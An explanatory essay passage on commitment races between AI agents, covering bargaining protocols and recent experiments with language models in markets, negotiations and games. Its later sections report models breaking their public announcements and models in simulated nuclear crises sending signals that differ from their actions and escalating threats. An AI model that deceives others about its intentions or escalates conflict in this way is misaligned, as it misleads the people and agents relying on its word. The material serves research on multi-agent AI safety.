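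One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent sticks to its policy whatever it observes but can change it through further reasoning. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto objects that the line between observing and reasoning is not sharp, and that other agents might exploit those that follow this rule. The commenter was willing to accept some losses to avoid the problems caused by committing before thinking.

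Another suggestion in the discussion was to resist bullies some of the time. Suppose Ann holds course one time in ten when she sees that Ben has thrown out his wheel. Ben then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 he would get if both swerved, so he has no reason to throw it out. If he does so anyway, Ann averages −1.9, compared with −1 if she always swerved.

Ann's policy deters Ben only if he expects it before he commits. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, makes this point in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). If Ben committed because he expected Ann to follow a different policy, her actual policy can no longer influence him.

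Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to solve such problems, since they will reason much better than people. Soto doubts that intelligence helps here as it does elsewhere. A better Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. Smarter agents may likewise find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more for themselves. Soto still thinks practical measures could make clashes much rarer, even if none works for every possible prior.

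### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) According to the post, an agent faces only two deadlines. It must commit before it learns the other agents' commitments by simulating them, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for them to simulate. The post argues that neither deadline is urgent, since an agent can refuse to look at the others, think for as long as it needs, and then commit.

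This is like sealed bidding, except that each agent has to seal its own bid and refrain from looking at the others. Because the agents choose blindly, their demands may still overlap, so the post proposes that they punish each other in proportion to the overlap.

Suppose two agents each demand 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent. It then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with *x* per cent,

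*x* = 49 − (51 − *x*)/2, so *x* = 47.

The demands overlap by 2 points, and the agents destroy 6. Under this rule, agents who make the same demand always destroy three times the overlap. If both demand 60 per cent, for example, they destroy 60 per cent of the pie and keep 20 per cent each. If both demand two thirds, they destroy the whole pie.

The extra half point discourages agents from demanding too much. With it, an agent that demands 70 per cent against one that demands 51 gets 28 per cent, and the other gets 9. If the extra half point were removed, the first agent would still get 49 per cent, so it would risk nothing by asking for more.

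The author published the post on 12 April 2025 and was less sure a day later. The argument assumed that an agent could think carefully about its commitment without accidentally imagining the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working.

On 16 April the author described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent seems to gain by making an exception for rivals that committed irreversibly before they could foresee the exception. Yielding to them avoids a fight, and it can't have encouraged them to commit, because they didn't expect it. But if agents generally make this exception, those that commit early and in ignorance benefit, so agents again have a reason to race. The author still thought that proportionate punishment could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

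### Making a clash less costly

CLR's agenda starts from a similar clash, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out.

CLR is working on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In one version, called a renegotiation program, each agent keeps its original demand, but if a conflict results, each proposes a settlement that is better for both than fighting. They accept the settlement if their proposals match.

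The agents don't have to agree in advance on what is fair. But they could demand more if clashes did them less harm. If every clash ended in an even split, for instance, an agent would risk nothing by demanding 90 per cent. Others will therefore agree to such a program only if it doesn't lead to higher demands, and *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* treats the exact conditions as an open question.

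CLR expects advanced AI systems to use these methods by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might rule the methods out by mistake. It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the methods, even when given a lot of background. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that outside researchers at a workshop in February stressed that it is important to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour.

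### A commitment that comes back

A protocol called Boomerang would delay the moment at which a commitment becomes binding. It is as if Ann's steering wheel flew back to her after a minute and she had one chance to catch it. The protocol has three basic rules:

1. A commitment becomes final only after a fixed time, such as one minute.
2. Before the minute is up, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment and submits a hash of its decision. It reveals the decision afterwards.
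3. The decision may depend on another agent's decision, but only if the other agent's commitment becomes final first.

Suppose Ann throws out her wheel one second into the game, and Ben throws out his a second later, before he has seen hers. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under Boomerang, Ben can submit "I withdraw if Ann keeps her commitment", while the third rule stops Ann from making her decision depend on his. Ann can therefore expect Ben to withdraw, and he can do so safely. He could still keep his commitment and hope to frighten her, but that would be riskier.

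Ben might try to frighten Ann by showing her his decision early. To discourage this, the protocol lets anyone who knows a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, so Ann could cancel his.

A fourth rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result by allowing the first agent to make its decision depend on a later offer. In one example, the driver who swerves loses 20 by hitting a shrubbery, and the other gains 10. The second driver offers to stop, admit defeat and pay 1 if the first driver also stops. The first driver then gets 11 instead of 10, and the second loses 1 instead of 20.

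Under Boomerang, nothing takes effect immediately, as in the timed rounds on Arbitrum and in batch auctions. But Boomerang preserves the value of arriving slightly earlier, which those rounds reduce. Ann wins because she published one second before Ben, and her lead would be just as useful with an hour's delay. Boomerang would therefore prevent the crash, but the race to go first would continue.

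The system could instead treat all commitments published in the same minute as tied and pick one at random. A one-second lead would then matter only if the minute ended between the two commitments, about one time in 60. But agents might enter the draw many times under different names, so the system would have to identify the agent behind each entry. Bots on some rollups already send duplicate transactions in a similar way.

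### Who would enforce the delay?

Arbitrum can impose rounds because a transaction on its network has no effect until the sequencer runs it. An AI agent that binds itself by rewriting its own code doesn't need a sequencer. Boomerang therefore works only if agents find it easier or more credible to commit through a shared system than outside it. That system must also establish when each commitment was published and reject those that take effect too soon.

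Ethereum or a powerful international body could play this role, but somebody would have to persuade its operators to adopt the rules. Once most agents used the system, others would have a reason to join. Its users could also punish agents that committed elsewhere, though each would prefer to leave the punishing to others.

Agents could also evade the rules while using the system. Ben could give a reliable third party the key to his account and announce publicly that he will hold course. The third party would submit the matching hash and keep secret the random number used to make it. Ann would have good reason to believe the announcement, but without the random number she couldn't prove that she knew the commitment's contents, so she couldn't cancel it.

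*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists other ways for agents to make commitments, including escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts, in which a pledge binds only if enough others make one too. These usually depend on someone outside the deal, such as a court or whoever holds the money, who could insist on a waiting period but could not delay a commitment that an agent enforces on itself.

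### When the first offer wins

No published experiment seems to have given language models the central choice in a commitment race, which is whether to bind themselves early or wait to learn more. Several recent experiments test parts of the problem, and their clearest results are about speed.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents buy and sell restaurant meals and home repairs. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions and pay, while businesses' agents answer and send proposals. The researchers told each customer's agent to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models, including some smaller open ones, and ran every experiment five times.

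Customers' agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but the smallest advantage was only 4.5-fold. In that case, GPT-4.1 was choosing contractors, and it took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first.

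Businesses in such a market would have a strong reason to spend money on speed instead of better offers. But the experiment shows only the incentive, because the simulated businesses did not learn from earlier results or invest in faster replies. It also isn't a commitment race, because the first business wins when the customer's agent stops comparing offers, and its rivals have no reason to give way. It is closer to Arbitrum under arrival order, where the first bot to reach a trade took it.

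A marketplace might remove much of this advantage by collecting proposals for a few seconds and showing them together, but one proposal would still have to appear at the top of the list. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, picked the earlier-listed hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The other 23 responded to features such as price and quality. Batching should therefore help with most models, but with the weakest ones, businesses would compete for the top of the list instead.

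Opening offers also seem to influence language models in bargaining. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models haggled over a camera, and the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examined 1,080 supply contract negotiations opened by the buyer and 1,080 opened by the seller. The opening payment terms were strongly correlated with the final ones when the buyer went first, and less strongly when the seller did.

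These opening offers don't bind anyone, so their effect is different from that of a commitment. The correlation could also have another cause, since a buyer willing to accept certain terms may both propose them at the start and agree to them at the end.

### Do models keep their word or give in to threats?

An announcement can deter a rival only if the rival believes it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick do what they say they will do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement in turn, and then chose an action after hearing the others. The announcements were not binding.

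How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke them 96.7 per cent of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3 per cent of the time in one where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least. Llama broke them 98.4 per cent of the time in the first game, while in the second its rate fell from 72 to 10 per cent over the ten rounds.

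Breaking an announcement wasn't always selfish. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents said they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and all did worse.

None of the six games is Chicken. The closest is the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice, and each would prefer someone else to make it. Announcing "I won't volunteer" is a little like throwing out the steering wheel in Chicken. Claude broke 61.9 per cent of its announcements in this game. GPT-5.2 broke 10 per cent in the first round and 33 to 38 per cent by the fifth, and Shi and colleagues attribute the rise to agents learning to let others volunteer. GPT-5.2 had privately planned to break only 4.5 per cent of the announcements it broke, so it mostly seems to have changed course after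 hearing the others.

When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten rounds. In a game like Chicken, the same misunderstanding could cause a crash if one model treated its own announcement as binding and another treated it as empty talk.

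Talking can also make models more predictable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) had four small open models play four repeated two-player games, each presented in six ways. Without communication, the models changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time on average. When they could exchange one sentence before playing, this fell to 18.9 per cent. A rival can respond more easily to a player that changes its action less often, whether the rival wants to cooperate or take advantage.

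The experiment closest to a contest of threats is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and the signal did not have to match the action.

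Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. When both sides had high credibility, conflicts sped up. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines also had a large effect. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one.

These results count against the second step of Kokotajlo's argument, in which agents give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them. If agents don't give in, a threat gains nothing, and they have less reason to hurry to make one. But the models in Payne's crises kept threatening each other. Agents like these could end up in the damaging clash that Kokotajlo feared, even if they hadn't raced to commit first.

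The models may have been acting out the roles in the story, and 21 games are too few to estimate how often models behave this way in general. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models in simplified AI development races, found that models could play equivalent games differently depending on how the games were presented. Models that refuse to back down when playing Cold War leaders might therefore behave quite differently when negotiating a contract.
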